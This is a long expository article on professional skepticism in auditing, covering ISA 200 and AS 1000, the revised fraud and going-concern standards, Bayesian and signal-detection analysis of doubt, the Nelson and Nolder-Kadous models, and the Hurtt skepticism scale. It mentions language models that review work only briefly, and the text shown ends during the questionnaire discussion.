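# Professional skepticism in auditors and inspectors: whether it can be trained, and the parallel in language models that review work

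## What professional skepticism means in auditing standards

Professional skepticism is the questioning attitude that auditing standards require of auditors. A skeptical auditor stays alert to signs of error or fraud and critically examines the evidence a company supplies, rather than taking its figures on trust. Regulators regard this attitude as essential to a good audit and often complain that auditors lack it. Accounting researchers have tried to measure it with questionnaires and to increase it through training, rewards and changes in supervision. A related problem has since arisen with language models that review work by people or other models. Such a model may approve faulty work, and one that has learned to object may also object to sound work. An intervention can make a person or model better at telling sound work from faulty work, or only more likely to object, and the two results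 are easy to confuse.

### What an audit does

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and each figure implies claims that auditors call assertions. If a furniture wholesaler reports annual revenue of $40 million, its managers are asserting that the sales took place, that they belong to that year and that the amounts are right. An outside auditor gathers evidence on these assertions, for instance by matching invoices to delivery notes or asking customers what they owe, and then gives an opinion on the statements as a whole.

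In much of the world, auditing rules come from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The basic text is *International Standard on Auditing 200*, or ISA 200. It requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free from material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the statements report and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. It is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the statements. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not certainty, because most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

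Some auditors plan their work with a formula for audit risk, the chance that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement. In the textbook version, audit risk equals the risk that such a misstatement exists multiplied by the risk that the auditor's procedures fail to detect it. If a firm accepts an audit risk of 5 percent and estimates the risk of misstatement at 25 percent, it can tolerate procedures that would miss a misstatement one time in five. If doubts about the managers lead the firm to raise its estimate to 50 percent, the tolerable miss rate falls to one in ten, and the firm has to gather more or better evidence.

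ISA 200's definition of audit risk excludes the possibility that an auditor declares sound financial statements to be misstated, a risk the IAASB considers ordinarily insignificant. That is plausible for final opinions, because managers have good reason to contest a false objection and produce evidence against it. It is less obviously true of the many smaller objections that auditors raise during the audit, each of which takes time to answer.

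### The definition in ISA 200

The IAASB defines professional skepticism as an attitude that includes a "questioning mind", alertness to conditions that may point to misstatement, and "a critical assessment of audit evidence".

An auditor with a questioning mind checks explanations instead of just writing them down. Suppose the wholesaler's finance director says that revenue jumped in December because a hotel chain placed a large order. The auditor considers what else could have caused the jump, such as January deliveries recorded early, and asks for the delivery notes.

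Alertness means noticing things the auditor was not looking for. The IAASB's fraud standard, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), known as ISA 240 (Revised), lists signs that a document may not be authentic. They include duplicated serial numbers, an unexpected change of font, and an electronic file edited after the date it was supposedly final. The wholesaler's auditor might be checking only that invoices add up, and notice that two invoices to the hotel chain have the same number. Researchers call this a red flag, meaning evidence that does not fit what the client claims. Auditors do not have to run procedures designed specifically to find forged documents, so finding a forgery depends largely on whether they notice such signs.

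Critical assessment means judging how strong the evidence is. ISA 200 gives the example of a material amount supported only by a single document of a kind open to fraud. If the only support for the hotel order is a contract that the finance director emailed over, the auditor should want evidence directly from the hotel. The auditor should also avoid generalizing too far from what the evidence covers, since ten clean invoices from one warehouse are weak evidence about the other.

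A person can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another. Some auditors ask many questions but accept poor answers, and others carefully assess the documents they have but don't notice that one is missing. Training that improves one habit may therefore leave the others unchanged.

### Standards in the United States and for other auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Its current wording on skepticism is in *AS 1000* (2024), which applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. Much like ISA 200, *AS 1000* defines skepticism in terms of a questioning mind and a critical assessment of audit evidence. Unlike ISA 200, it puts alertness to possible misstatement in a separate list of what exercising skepticism includes. The list also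 includes evaluating supporting and contradicting evidence objectively, not settling for evidence that is less than persuasive, and considering possible bias in management and in the auditors themselves.

Several commenters wanted the PCAOB to drop the reference to the auditor's own bias. The PCAOB (2024) kept it, explaining in its adopting release that the conditions of audit work create pressures that can allow unconscious bias. These pressures favor accepting the client's figures, since an auditor may want to avoid a conflict with management, meet the company's filing deadline, earn a high client satisfaction rating, hold down costs or sell the client other services.

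The US definition also extends slightly beyond audit evidence to other information that auditors obtain to comply with PCAOB rules. The board's example is a form on which a firm reports who took part in the audit. An auditor filling it in might notice that another firm's reported hours do not match the amount of work it had.

Government auditors have the same general duty where their audit office follows the international public-sector standards. The IDI, which supports national audit offices, reproduces the public-sector requirement in its checklist *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025). The requirement matches the one in ISA 200 word for word. Internal auditors, who check the organization they work for, follow the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, which also require professional skepticism.

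Audit firms assign an engagement quality reviewer to some audits. This person examines the team's main judgments before the firm issues its report, and must evaluate how well the team exercised professional skepticism. The IAASB holds, however, that the reviewer does not exercise professional skepticism, because the term generally refers to obtaining and evaluating audit evidence.

### The neutral view and presumptive doubt

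Researchers disagree about what a skeptic should assume at the start. Under the neutral view, a skeptic assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty and weighs the evidence evenly. Under presumptive doubt, a skeptic leans toward expecting a fault and needs stronger evidence to accept a claim than to reject it. Suppose the auditor asks the hotel chain whether it owes the wholesaler $2 million. A neutral auditor gives a "yes" the same scrutiny as a "no", while a presumptive doubter might follow up a "yes" with a call to the hotel's head office but accept a "no" without checking.

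The general statements in the standards are mostly neutral about management's honesty. AS 1000 tells auditors not to assume "that management is honest or dishonest". Under ISA 200, an auditor may accept documents as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise, and cannot be expected to disregard past experience of the managers' integrity. The provision on past experience arguably favors trust, but the standard adds that believing managers are honest does not justify accepting weak evidence.

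The standards ask auditors to be even-handed toward managers, but some specific rules lean toward suspicion. Under ISA 240 (Revised), auditors must presume that revenue carries a risk of material misstatement due to fraud, and must record their reasons if they conclude that the presumption does not apply. They must also treat management's power to override controls as a fraud risk in every audit, whatever they think of the managers. The company bears the burden of proof, so auditors cannot simply give a clean opinion when the evidence is insufficient to settle a material question.

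In 2000 a US panel on audit effectiveness recommended going further, with a phase of forensic-style fieldwork in which auditors would presume that managers might be dishonest, collude or falsify documents. An investor group raised the panel's views again during the consultation on AS 1000, but the PCAOB declined to establish a presumption of dishonesty, saying this would have implications well beyond the standard. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) records that when the board revised its fraud standard, some respondents wanted auditors to adopt a "suspicious mindset" and wanted stronger verbs such as "challenge" and "reconsider". The board refused both, to avoid blurring the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one. However, it had put the same verbs into its guidance on auditing accounting estimates in 2018.

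Regulators still use the word in a way that leans toward presumptive doubt. Mark Nelson, an accounting researcher, observed in a 2009 literature review that regulators invoke skepticism mainly after auditors have failed to doubt enough. When a company collapses, investigators find warnings that the auditor passed over, but nobody investigates an audit because someone spent a week chasing an innocent discrepancy. Routine inspections produce similar complaints. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, refers to concerns about professional care and skepticism that PCAOB inspections "consistently identify". Cases selected this way are good evidence that auditors sometimes doubt too little, but they provide almost no information about how often auditors doubt too much.

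Whether an experiment shows that training worked depends on which of the two views is used. If skepticism is presumptive doubt, any training that makes auditors more suspicious has raised it. Under a neutral definition, training must make auditors better at weighing evidence, and an auditor who becomes equally more suspicious of sound and faulty accounts has not improved.

### The revised standards on fraud and going concern

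The IAASB has recently rewritten two standards with skepticism in mind. Both take effect for audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. For companies that report by calendar year, they first apply to the 2027 accounts, so inspectors will have few finished audits to judge before 2028. The IAASB (2025) has encouraged jurisdictions to consider adopting the fraud standard early.

ISA 570 (Revised 2024) covers going concern, the question of whether a company can stay in business. Managers assess this, and the auditor evaluates their assessment. According to the IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), the auditor must now do so without bias, consider contradictory as well as supporting evidence, and evaluate the managers' method, data and significant assumptions. The auditor must also consider whether judgments that look reasonable individually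 suggest bias when taken together. For example, the wholesaler's managers might forecast that sales will grow by 4 percent, that the bank will renew its loan and that rents will stay flat. Each forecast could be defensible, but if all three err on the hopeful side, the pattern is evidence of bias.

The main changes to skepticism in ISA 240 (Revised) are these:

- Auditors must stay alert throughout the audit for fraud risk factors and for circumstances that may indicate fraud.
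- When people in the company give inconsistent answers, auditors must investigate, whether the answers come from managers, directors, internal auditors or other staff.
- In responding to fraud risks, auditors must not favor evidence that supports management's assertions or exclude evidence that may contradict them.
- Before finishing, auditors must evaluate whether their fraud risk assessments still hold and whether they have enough evidence.

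The board also deleted two passages, despite objections to both. Under the old standard, auditors had to maintain skepticism regardless of their past experience of the managers' honesty. Some respondents thought this was a useful reminder to set old beliefs aside. The IAASB concluded that mentioning past experience could distract auditors from the present engagement, which it wanted them to approach with a "fresh pair of eyes".

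The other deleted passage allowed auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms and professional bodies feared that deleting it would seem to make auditors responsible for authenticating documents. Regulators supported the deletion and wanted the board to remove the same principle from ISA 200, the general standard. The board left that question to a separate project on audit evidence, so the principle remains in ISA 200 although it was removed from the fraud standard. Little may change in practice, because auditors must still investigate when something suggests that a document is false and still have no duty to look for forgeries.

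The new rule on unbiased evidence names only bias that helps management: seeking out evidence that corroborates management's account and leaving out evidence that contradicts it. The IAASB describes the rule more broadly in a fact sheet that shares the standard's title, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, as a ban on bias toward either kind of evidence. An auditor who gathered only damaging evidence would breach the general duty of objectivity, but not the wording of this rule. The board had already written similar rules for accounting estimates and risk assessment in 2018 and 2019, so only the extension to fraud is new.

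### Traits, states, judgments and actions

Auditing standards treat skepticism as one thing that an auditor maintains throughout an audit, but researchers have had to divide it into parts.

Trait skepticism is a person's lasting tendency to be skeptical. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, most often with the 30-item scale that Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. State skepticism is what a person shows in a particular task or situation, and it can be higher or lower than their trait skepticism. For example, a skeptical auditor may still accept a thin explanation late at night before a filing deadline. *The Role of the Auditor* (2025), published by the Center for Audit Quality, a US body that represents audit firms, describes applying skepticism as "inherently judgment-based and situational". The IAASB warns about the last stage of an audit, when time is short and late evidence may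 undermine what the team already believes. One commenter on AS 1000 questioned whether every auditor can maintain professional skepticism consistently throughout an audit and pointed to a lack of research, but the PCAOB kept the requirement.

Nelson's review also distinguishes skeptical judgment from skeptical action. An auditor who rates the risk of misstatement as higher after looking at the hotel order has made a skeptical judgment, and takes a skeptical action by asking the hotel for confirmation or telling the audit manager. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's standard setter, the AUASB, describes the same sequence. The auditor applies the skeptical attitude in making judgments, which then provide the basis for action.

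Auditors can fail at either stage. A junior auditor may see the problem clearly but keep quiet because raising it would upset the client or take the team over budget. More training in spotting problems would do little for that person, but a different reaction from the manager might help a lot. Staff can also act without suspecting anything, for example by sending customers extra confirmations because the firm requires them. An experiment that records only risk ratings, or only the amount of evidence people request, therefore measures only part of what the standards require.

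The difficulty extends to real audits, because audit files don't directly record an auditor's attitude. The PCAOB added no new documentation requirement for skepticism and expects auditors to demonstrate it through the procedures and conclusions they record. Inspectors therefore have to infer an auditor's judgment from the actions in the files.

### What a trainable disposition would require

A disposition is a settled tendency to respond in a certain way, so to show that training can produce one, researchers would have to find a change that lasts. Auditors who have just attended a session on fraud will probably be more suspicious for the rest of the afternoon, but that is a temporary change of state. Researchers would need to test them weeks or months later, during ordinary work, when nobody has reminded them of the course.

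The change would also have to carry over to new tasks. Auditors who practice on overvalued inventory may learn only the signs of overvalued inventory. That is useful, but the standards require an attitude that auditors apply throughout an audit, including to frauds that no course covered. A fair test would give trained and untrained auditors a different kind of account from the one used in training, with different warning signs, and compare their results.

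Finally, the training would have to improve the checking itself, which is the requirement that is easiest to overlook in a study. If every file in an experiment contains a misstatement, a participant who objects to everything gets a perfect score. The files have to include sound accounts too, because extra doubt can both catch more faults and raise more false alarms. For people who rely on accounts, training has succeeded if auditors afterwards object more often to the faulty files without an equal increase in objections to the sound ones.

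## Why more doubt is not always better checking

How worried an auditor should be by a red flag depends on how often such flags appear in sound accounts and on how common misstatements are in the first place. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. It is simplest when stated in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds of a misstatement after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

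The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up in misstated accounts than in sound ones.

### Red flags when most accounts are sound

Suppose an audit firm checks 1,000 accounts, 20 of which are misstated, and finds duplicate invoice numbers in 80 percent of the misstated accounts and 10 percent of the sound ones. That is 16 misstated accounts and 98 sound ones, so an account with duplicate numbers has a 14 percent chance (16 in 114) of being misstated. Equivalently, duplicate numbers have a likelihood ratio of 8, so they raise the odds of misstatement from 1:49 to 8:49.

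An auditor who forgot the base rate, the share of accounts that are misstated, might reason that because the flag is eight times as common in misstated accounts as in correct ones, the odds of misstatement must be 8 to 1, or an 89 percent chance. That would be right only if half of all accounts were misstated.

A good checker has to be able to drop a suspicion as well as form one, and the auditor can do both by applying the rule again as more evidence comes in. Suppose that, among accounts with duplicate invoice numbers, a missing delivery note is ten times as common when the account is misstated. If the note is missing, the odds of misstatement rise to 80 to 49, a 62 percent chance. If the auditor instead finds a signed note of a kind that is ten times as common in sound accounts, the chance falls to 1.6 percent, slightly below what it was before the duplicate numbers were found.

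The 2 percent base rate is invented, but misstatements large enough to matter do seem to be rare. The working paper *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, cites a 2014 study in which Durney and colleagues examined 160 uses of audit sampling on 51 audits. Nearly 60 percent turned up no misstatement, and in 90 percent the misstatement was at most 0.5 percent of the recorded balance. These figures exclude anything the auditors missed, such as a well-hidden fraud. They also don't give the rate of material misstatement directly, but it was probably below 10 percent, since an error of more than 0.5 percent in one balance can still be too small to matter to the financial statements as a whole.

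Of the 112 audit seniors in Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's own experiment, 26 percent said they had never detected a material misstatement. Most had found at least one, but presumably after checking a great many accounts.

When faults are this rare, a red flag is more likely to come from a sound account than from a misstated one, which the working paper calls a "false positive paradox". This makes it hard for auditors to learn from experience which flags matter. With the figures above, an auditor who followed up seven flagged accounts would find one misstatement on average, but about a third of such auditors would find none. Those who found none could easily conclude that duplicate invoice numbers mean nothing, although the flag multiplies the odds of misstatement by eight.

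### When a follow-up is worth its cost

A 14 percent chance of misstatement may or may not justify more work. Suppose a follow-up costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the account turned out to be misstated. An auditor who follows up pays C whatever the result. An auditor who does not will lose nothing if the account is sound and L if it is misstated, which averages out at p × L, where p is the probability of misstatement. It is therefore worth following up when

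p > C / L

If a follow-up costs $5,000 in staff time and a missed misstatement would do $100,000 of damage, the auditor should follow up any account with more than a 5 percent chance of being misstated. That includes accounts with duplicate invoice numbers, at 14 percent, but not the 886 accounts without them, of which only 4, or about 0.5 percent, are misstated. If a follow-up would catch only half of misstatements, it would prevent an average of $50,000 of damage per misstated account, and the cutoff would rise to 10 percent.

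In this example, following up all 114 flagged accounts would cost $570,000 and avoid $1.6 million of losses, but the auditor would find nothing wrong in 98 of them (86 percent). Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer use the term "costly skepticism" for appropriate doubt that takes time or damages goodwill when there is no misstatement to find. A supervisor who judged each of these justified follow-ups by its result would usually be criticizing a correct decision.

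Accountants have used rules of this kind in factory management for decades. When production costs exceed the expected figure, a manager must decide whether to look for a fault or attribute the overrun to chance. Gribbin's *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances* (1989) credits the founding model to Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke (1961). In their notation, p is the probability that nothing is wrong, and the manager investigates if C < (1 − p)L, which is the same rule. Dyckman objected in 1969 that the model ignored prior information, such as an experienced manager's sense of how often the process goes wrong, and corrected this with a version based on Bayes' rule. Ignoring that information is the same mistake as reading the duplicate invoices as an 89 percent chance of misstatement.

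The calculation does not always have to be precise. In 1976, according to Gribbin, Magee simulated seven rules for investigating cost overruns and compared their total costs. The most elaborate rule, which took future decisions into account, worked best, but it was not much better than investigating any cost more than two standard deviations above the expected figure. Auditors have a harder job than managers who see the same kind of number every month and can learn how much it normally varies.

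The rule needs calibrated doubt, meaning probabilities that match how often accounts are misstated. If an auditor gives a group of accounts a 14 percent chance of being misstated but only 3 percent of them are, the auditor will follow up many accounts that fall below the 5 percent cutoff. Scoring rules, which grade stated probabilities against outcomes, are one way to train calibration.

How much follow-up is worthwhile also depends on whose costs are counted. Follow-up time comes out of the auditor's budget, while investors bear much of the loss from a misstatement that nobody catches. Auditors who consider only their own costs will fail to pursue some accounts that investors would want checked, even if they judge the probability of a misstatement perfectly. But an auditor who takes the neutral view of managers' honesty may still follow up readily because missing a misstatement is so expensive.

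### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates two reasons why one checker might object more often than another. It assumes that every account makes the checker suspicious to some degree. Misstated accounts arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound accounts look odd and some frauds look ordinary. The checker objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold.

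Discrimination is how well the checker's suspicion separates misstated accounts from sound ones. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of account. The usual measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. A checker with a d′ of zero cannot tell the accounts apart at all. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate, the share of misstated accounts that the checker objects to, and the false alarm rate, the share of sound accounts that the checker objects to:

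d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.84 for 80 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent.

In the illustrative example, suppose a checker reviews the same 1,000 accounts, catches 80 percent of the misstated ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. That makes 16 hits and 98 false alarms, and d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. The table compares this checker's results with two ways of catching 18 misstatements.

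| | Misstatements caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Objections that are correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 16 | 98 | 14% | 2.12 |
| Lower threshold only | 18 | 196 | 8% | 2.12 |
| Better discrimination only | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2.56 |

The checker's threshold starts at 1.28 standard deviations above the average sound account. If a stern lecture on fraud lowers it to 0.84, the hit rate rises to 90 percent, but the false alarm rate doubles to 20 percent. The checker now flags more accounts but is no better at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

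Suppose the checker instead learns which oddities tend to accompany misstatements. Misstated accounts now stand out more, and d′ rises to 2.56. With the threshold unchanged, the hit rate again reaches 90 percent, but false alarms stay at 98. In a study that counted only hits, both kinds of training would appear to make the checker more skeptical by the same amount.

The more familiar measure, the percentage of correct decisions, can also mislead. The original checker decides correctly on 898 of the 1,000 accounts, or 89.8 percent. Lowering the threshold cuts this to 80.2 percent, although discrimination is unchanged. Someone who approved every account without checking any would score 98 percent. In *Analysis of Diagnostic Tasks in Accounting Research Using Signal Detection Theory*, Ramsay and Tubbs (2005) found that most accounting research on such tasks relied on percentage correct. They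 called the measure invalid and unreliable, mainly because it does not control for a checker's general tendency to favor one answer over the other.

A lower threshold can be worthwhile. In the example it leads to 100 more objections, 2 of them correct. If each objection costs $5,000 to follow up, the extra work comes to $500,000, which is worthwhile if each missed misstatement does more than $250,000 of damage. Better discrimination helps even if the damage is only $100,000, because it catches the same two misstatements with almost no extra work.

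*When should the fire alarm go off*, an online essay on when to act on a warning, shows that, for a given level of discrimination, the best threshold depends only on how common the event is and how its cost compares with the cost of acting. With the 5 percent cutoff and a base rate of 2 percent, an auditor should follow up when the evidence is at least 2.6 times as likely to come from a misstated account as from a sound one. If only 0.2 percent of accounts are misstated, the evidence has to be at least 26 times as likely. At a base rate of 20 percent, the auditor should follow up even without a red flag, unless the evidence points fairly strongly toward a sound account.

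According to Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, firms routinely train auditors on cases that contain misstatements. Trainees who take those cases as typical will learn to act on suspicion as readily as if nearly every suspicion were right. Back at work, they will either raise many false alarms or stop acting on their suspicions after too many prove unfounded. The working paper suggests changing the training so that junior auditors and supervisors get used to justified skepticism that finds no misstatement.

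Fraud by managers is a particularly hard case. If only 5 of the 1,000 accounts were fraudulent, the original checker would catch 4 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. *A signal detection theory approach to analyzing the efficiency and effectiveness* (Karim and Siegel, 1998) applied the theory to this kind of fraud and concluded that auditors must accept disproportionate false alarms. Many false alarms therefore don't by themselves show excessive doubt. Judging that also requires knowing the hit rate, the base rate and the costs.

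To estimate one checker's d′, researchers need that person's decisions on several sound accounts and several misstated ones, because a single decision can't show how suspicion varies from account to account. If each auditor judges just one case, researchers can only compare groups, for instance by randomly giving half the auditors a sound version and half a misstated one.

### Nelson's model

Signal detection describes how well an auditor performs but doesn't explain why. The best-known account of the causes is in Mark Nelson's 2009 review. Nelson considers one auditor more skeptical than another if, given the same information, the first sees a higher risk that a claim in the accounts is wrong. This definition is close to presumptive doubt, and it measures how much an auditor doubts rather than how accurate the doubt is. Nelson conceded that by this definition an auditor can be too skeptical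 and make an audit needlessly expensive.

In Nelson's model, evidence leads to a skeptical judgment, which may lead to a skeptical action. The auditor's knowledge, traits, incentives, experience and training influence both the judgment and whether the auditor acts on it. A later review by Hurtt and three colleagues widened the list to cover characteristics of the auditor, the client, the evidence and the working environment.

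If the model is right, training will help auditors who lack knowledge more than those held back by something else, such as worry about going over budget. An auditor at the furniture wholesaler may never have learned that a burst of December sales followed by January returns can signal inflated revenue. A course could teach that pattern, and the auditor would then rate the risk higher when it appeared.

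In signal detection terms, knowing which patterns accompany misstatement should improve discrimination, while incentives are more likely to move the threshold. Auditors who fear punishment for missing a fraud have a reason to object more often, but fear alone doesn't help them identify which accounts are fraudulent. It could improve discrimination if it made them read the files more carefully. Nelson's model doesn't separate these effects, because it counts any rise in assessed risk as more skepticism.

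### Mindset and attitude

Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, propose a different view of skepticism, based on social psychology. They divide it into a mindset, which is how the auditor processes information, and an attitude, which is what the auditor believes and feels about the accounts and the evidence.

Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, suited to deciding what to do, from an implemental one, suited to carrying it out. People in a deliberative mindset consider both sides of a question, notice information that is not obviously relevant and take longer to reach a judgment. In an implemental mindset, they concentrate on the task and tend to overlook whatever doesn't fit it. Nolder and Kadous argue that auditing standards effectively describe the deliberative mindset, but that firms often encourage the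 implemental one. Senior staff assess the risks and design the tests, then give junior staff a list of procedures to check off.

The attitude includes beliefs, such as how likely revenue is to be misstated, and feelings, such as worry about that risk or comfort with the evidence. The two usually agree, but an auditor can rate a risk as low and still have a nagging doubt. When they conflict, feelings tend to guide behavior, especially under time pressure. Mindset and attitude also affect each other. Reading the evidence carefully changes how risky an account seems to an auditor, and sensing risk can prompt the auditor to read more carefully.

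Nolder and Kadous criticize treating a high risk rating as sufficient evidence of skepticism. An auditor may rate a risk as high out of vague unease, without working out what might be wrong, and will then have trouble choosing a test that could reveal it. They cite an experiment by Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous (2011) in which auditors intended to gather more persuasive evidence when they rated risk higher, but the tests they added would not have provided it. These auditors would have seemed more skeptical on a measure that counted only risk ratings or hours of work, though the extra work would have done little to reveal a misstatement.

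The alternative measures that Nolder and Kadous propose come closer to measuring discrimination, but some do so better than others. Measures of whether auditors give more weight to more reliable evidence, or how they divide their time between evidence for and against the managers' claims, reflect the quality of checking. Others count the red flags an auditor lists or the documents the auditor opens, and someone who regarded everything as suspicious could score well on those. Nolder and Kadous acknowledge that more evidence can make judgments worse. They still expect more skeptical auditors to search for longer, because deadlines keep real searches short and regulators mostly complain of too little evidence.

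Nolder and Kadous's account is more optimistic than one based on traits. They treat traits as innate, which would leave firms to rely mainly on hiring naturally skeptical people, but mindsets are fairly easy to change. A firm might change them by describing a task differently, holding a brainstorming session before the work begins, or having partners think aloud about the evidence in front of their staff. Nolder and Kadous also suggest testing whether standards would work better with verbs such as "question" and "be alert" instead of "obtain" and "review".

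They describe mindsets as "sticky" because a mindset adopted in one task carries over to the next until something changes it. This could help the effects of training last beyond the classroom. But if a change of task can undo a mindset, an auditor who returns from a course to a long checklist may soon slip back into the implemental mindset. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect lasting results from changing everyday work than from a single course.

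Feelings are a further obstacle to training. A course mostly changes what auditors believe. Nolder and Kadous argue that when beliefs and feelings conflict, firms are more likely to change behavior by targeting feelings, for example by pointing out penalties. That may well produce more objections. But unless worry about penalties also leads auditors to examine the evidence more closely, it will mainly lower their threshold for objecting to sound and misstated accounts alike.

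### The missing optimum

Neither Nelson nor Nolder and Kadous say how much skepticism is enough. Nolder and Kadous accept that auditors can overestimate risk and waste time on unnecessary questions, but they leave the optimal level outside the scope of their paper. Like most regulators, they assume that the usual problem is too little doubt.

Estimating the best level of suspicion under the follow-up rule requires the base rate of misstatement in the accounts, the cost of following up a doubt and the loss from missing a fault. All three vary from one account to another, so no single level of suspicion could be right for a whole audit. Petty cash, for example, needs a very different threshold from the valuation of a bank's loans. Without estimates of these quantities, a study that finds only that auditors have become more suspicious cannot show whether they were too trusting before or are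 too suspicious now.

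## Questionnaires that measure skepticism

Researchers need a measure of skepticism to compare auditors or test whether a course has changed them. The cheapest method is to ask people about themselves. On the Hurtt scale, the usual measure of trait skepticism, respondents rate how well 30 short statements describe them.

### How the Hurtt scale works

Hurtt drew on philosophy, auditing standards and earlier research on skepticism. As Quadackers (2009), in *A Study of Auditors’ Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments*, explains, the scale covers how people examine evidence, how well they understand those who supply it, and whether they act on it. Hurtt divided these into six traits:

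| Trait | Meaning | Items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning mind | Wanting reasons or proof | 3 | "I frequently question things that I see or hear." |
| Suspension of judgment | Waiting for enough evidence before deciding | 5 | "I take my time when making decisions." |
| Search for knowledge | General curiosity | 6 | "I relish learning." |
| Interpersonal understanding | Interest in people's motives | 5 | "I like to understand the reason for other people's behavior." |
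| Self-determination, or autonomy | Deciding for oneself whether the evidence is enough | 6 | "It is easy for other people to convince me." (reversed) |
| Self-confidence, or self-esteem | Having the courage to act on the evidence | 5 | "I have confidence in myself." |

Respondents answer each item on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Eight items describe someone who is not skeptical, so researchers subtract the answers to these from 7. An auditor who answers 2 to "It is easy for other people to convince me" gets 5 points. The total can range from 30 to 180, and a higher total means more trait skepticism.

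*Expanding The Scope of Professional Skepticism in Qatar* (Awadallah and Saadullah, 2024) explains that mixing the two kinds of statement should reduce the effect of people agreeing with everything out of habit. It does so only partly, because agreeing raises the score on 22 statements and lowers it on 8. Someone who circled "strongly agree" 30 times without reading the statements would score 140 (22 × 6 + 8 × 1), which is above the average for practicing auditors. With 15 statements of each kind, the same person would score 105, the middle of the scale.

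The total also gives some traits more weight than others. A questioning mind is the trait that the auditing standards name, but its three items contribute at most 18 of the 180 points, while curiosity can contribute 36 and self-confidence 30. An auditor who questions more, takes longer to decide and is harder to persuade can therefore score lower than one who is more curious, self-confident and interested in people. Suppose one auditor earns 6 points on every item about curiosity, self-confidence and interest in people, and 3 on each of the other 14, for a total of 138. A second auditor who earns 4 on each item in the first group and 5 on each of the others has a total of 134.

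### Typical scores and reliability

Average scores for students and auditors are similar. Hurtt reported a student average of 132.7, with scores from 77 to 175. Quadackers gave the scale to 181 auditors in the Dutch offices of two Big Four accounting firms and found an average of 131.7, with scores from 103 to 158. *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Goal Framing and Time Pressure*, Robinson's 2011 doctoral dissertation, reported an average of 139 among 65 final-year accounting students in the United States. The groups differ in country and language, so the gap between students and auditors is hard to interpret, but nothing in the scores suggests that years of auditing make people describe themselves as more skeptical.

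For *Impact of Auditors’ Industry Specialization and Longevity on Professional Skepticism* (2024), Sollfrey, Mekonnen and colleagues surveyed 68 members of two US professional bodies, one for accountants and one for fraud examiners. People who specialized more in one industry scored higher on the Hurtt scale, but years of experience made no significant difference. Together the two factors accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores. Specializing may make people more skeptical, or skeptical people may be more inclined to specialize, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations. The same problem arises with any high-scoring group, including people who chose to train as fraud examiners.

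Researchers usually judge the scale's reliability by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items. In its simplest form, it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An alpha above 0.70 is conventionally considered acceptable. Hurtt obtained 0.86 with 200 professional auditors, Quadackers 0.82 and Robinson 0.92. Alpha rises with the number of items, so these figures are less impressive than they look. With 30 items, an average correlation of only 0.17 between items produces an alpha of 0.86. The three questioning-mind items had an alpha of just 0.67 in Hurtt's data, even though that implies a much higher average correlation of 0.40. A high alpha for the whole scale therefore does not show that all 30 items measure one thing.

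Alpha also gives a rough estimate of how much chance affects one person's score. The typical error is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of (1 − alpha). In the Dutch sample the standard deviation was 10.7, so the typical error was about 4.5 points. A firm could be reasonably confident that two of these auditors really differed only if their scores were about 13 points apart. About two-thirds of such a group would score within 11 points of the average, so the scale can distinguish very high scorers from very low ones but cannot reliably rank most of the people in between.

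### Whether the six traits hold up

If the scale measures six traits, people should answer items about the same trait in similar ways. Factor analysis tests this by finding groups of items, called factors, on which people's answers tend to rise and fall together. An item's loading shows how strongly it belongs to a factor. In Hurtt's own American data, the items mostly grouped by trait as expected, although two written for the questioning mind grouped with other traits.

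Sayed Hussin and Iskandar (2013), in *Exploratory factor analysis on Hurtt's professional skepticism scale*, found that only five of the traits were relevant in Malaysia, with suspension of judgment dropping out. They attributed this to heavy workloads and deadlines, since respondents felt that waiting for more evidence would delay the audit. If that explanation is right, a questionnaire meant to measure a lasting trait was partly measuring conditions at work. Suspending judgment could still matter to skepticism in Malaysia, even if auditors there have little time for it.

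Awadallah and Saadullah gave Hurtt's questionnaire to 585 business students in Qatar, of whom 451 chose an Arabic translation and 134 the English original. Both versions produced seven factors, but only three resembled Hurtt's traits, including one that combined self-confidence with suspension of judgment. Because the two versions gave similar results, they suspected that culture rather than translation explained the difference from the American data. Their statistical method may also have contributed, because it treated the factors as unrelated, while Hurtt's analysis allowed them to correlate, as aspects of one disposition probably would.

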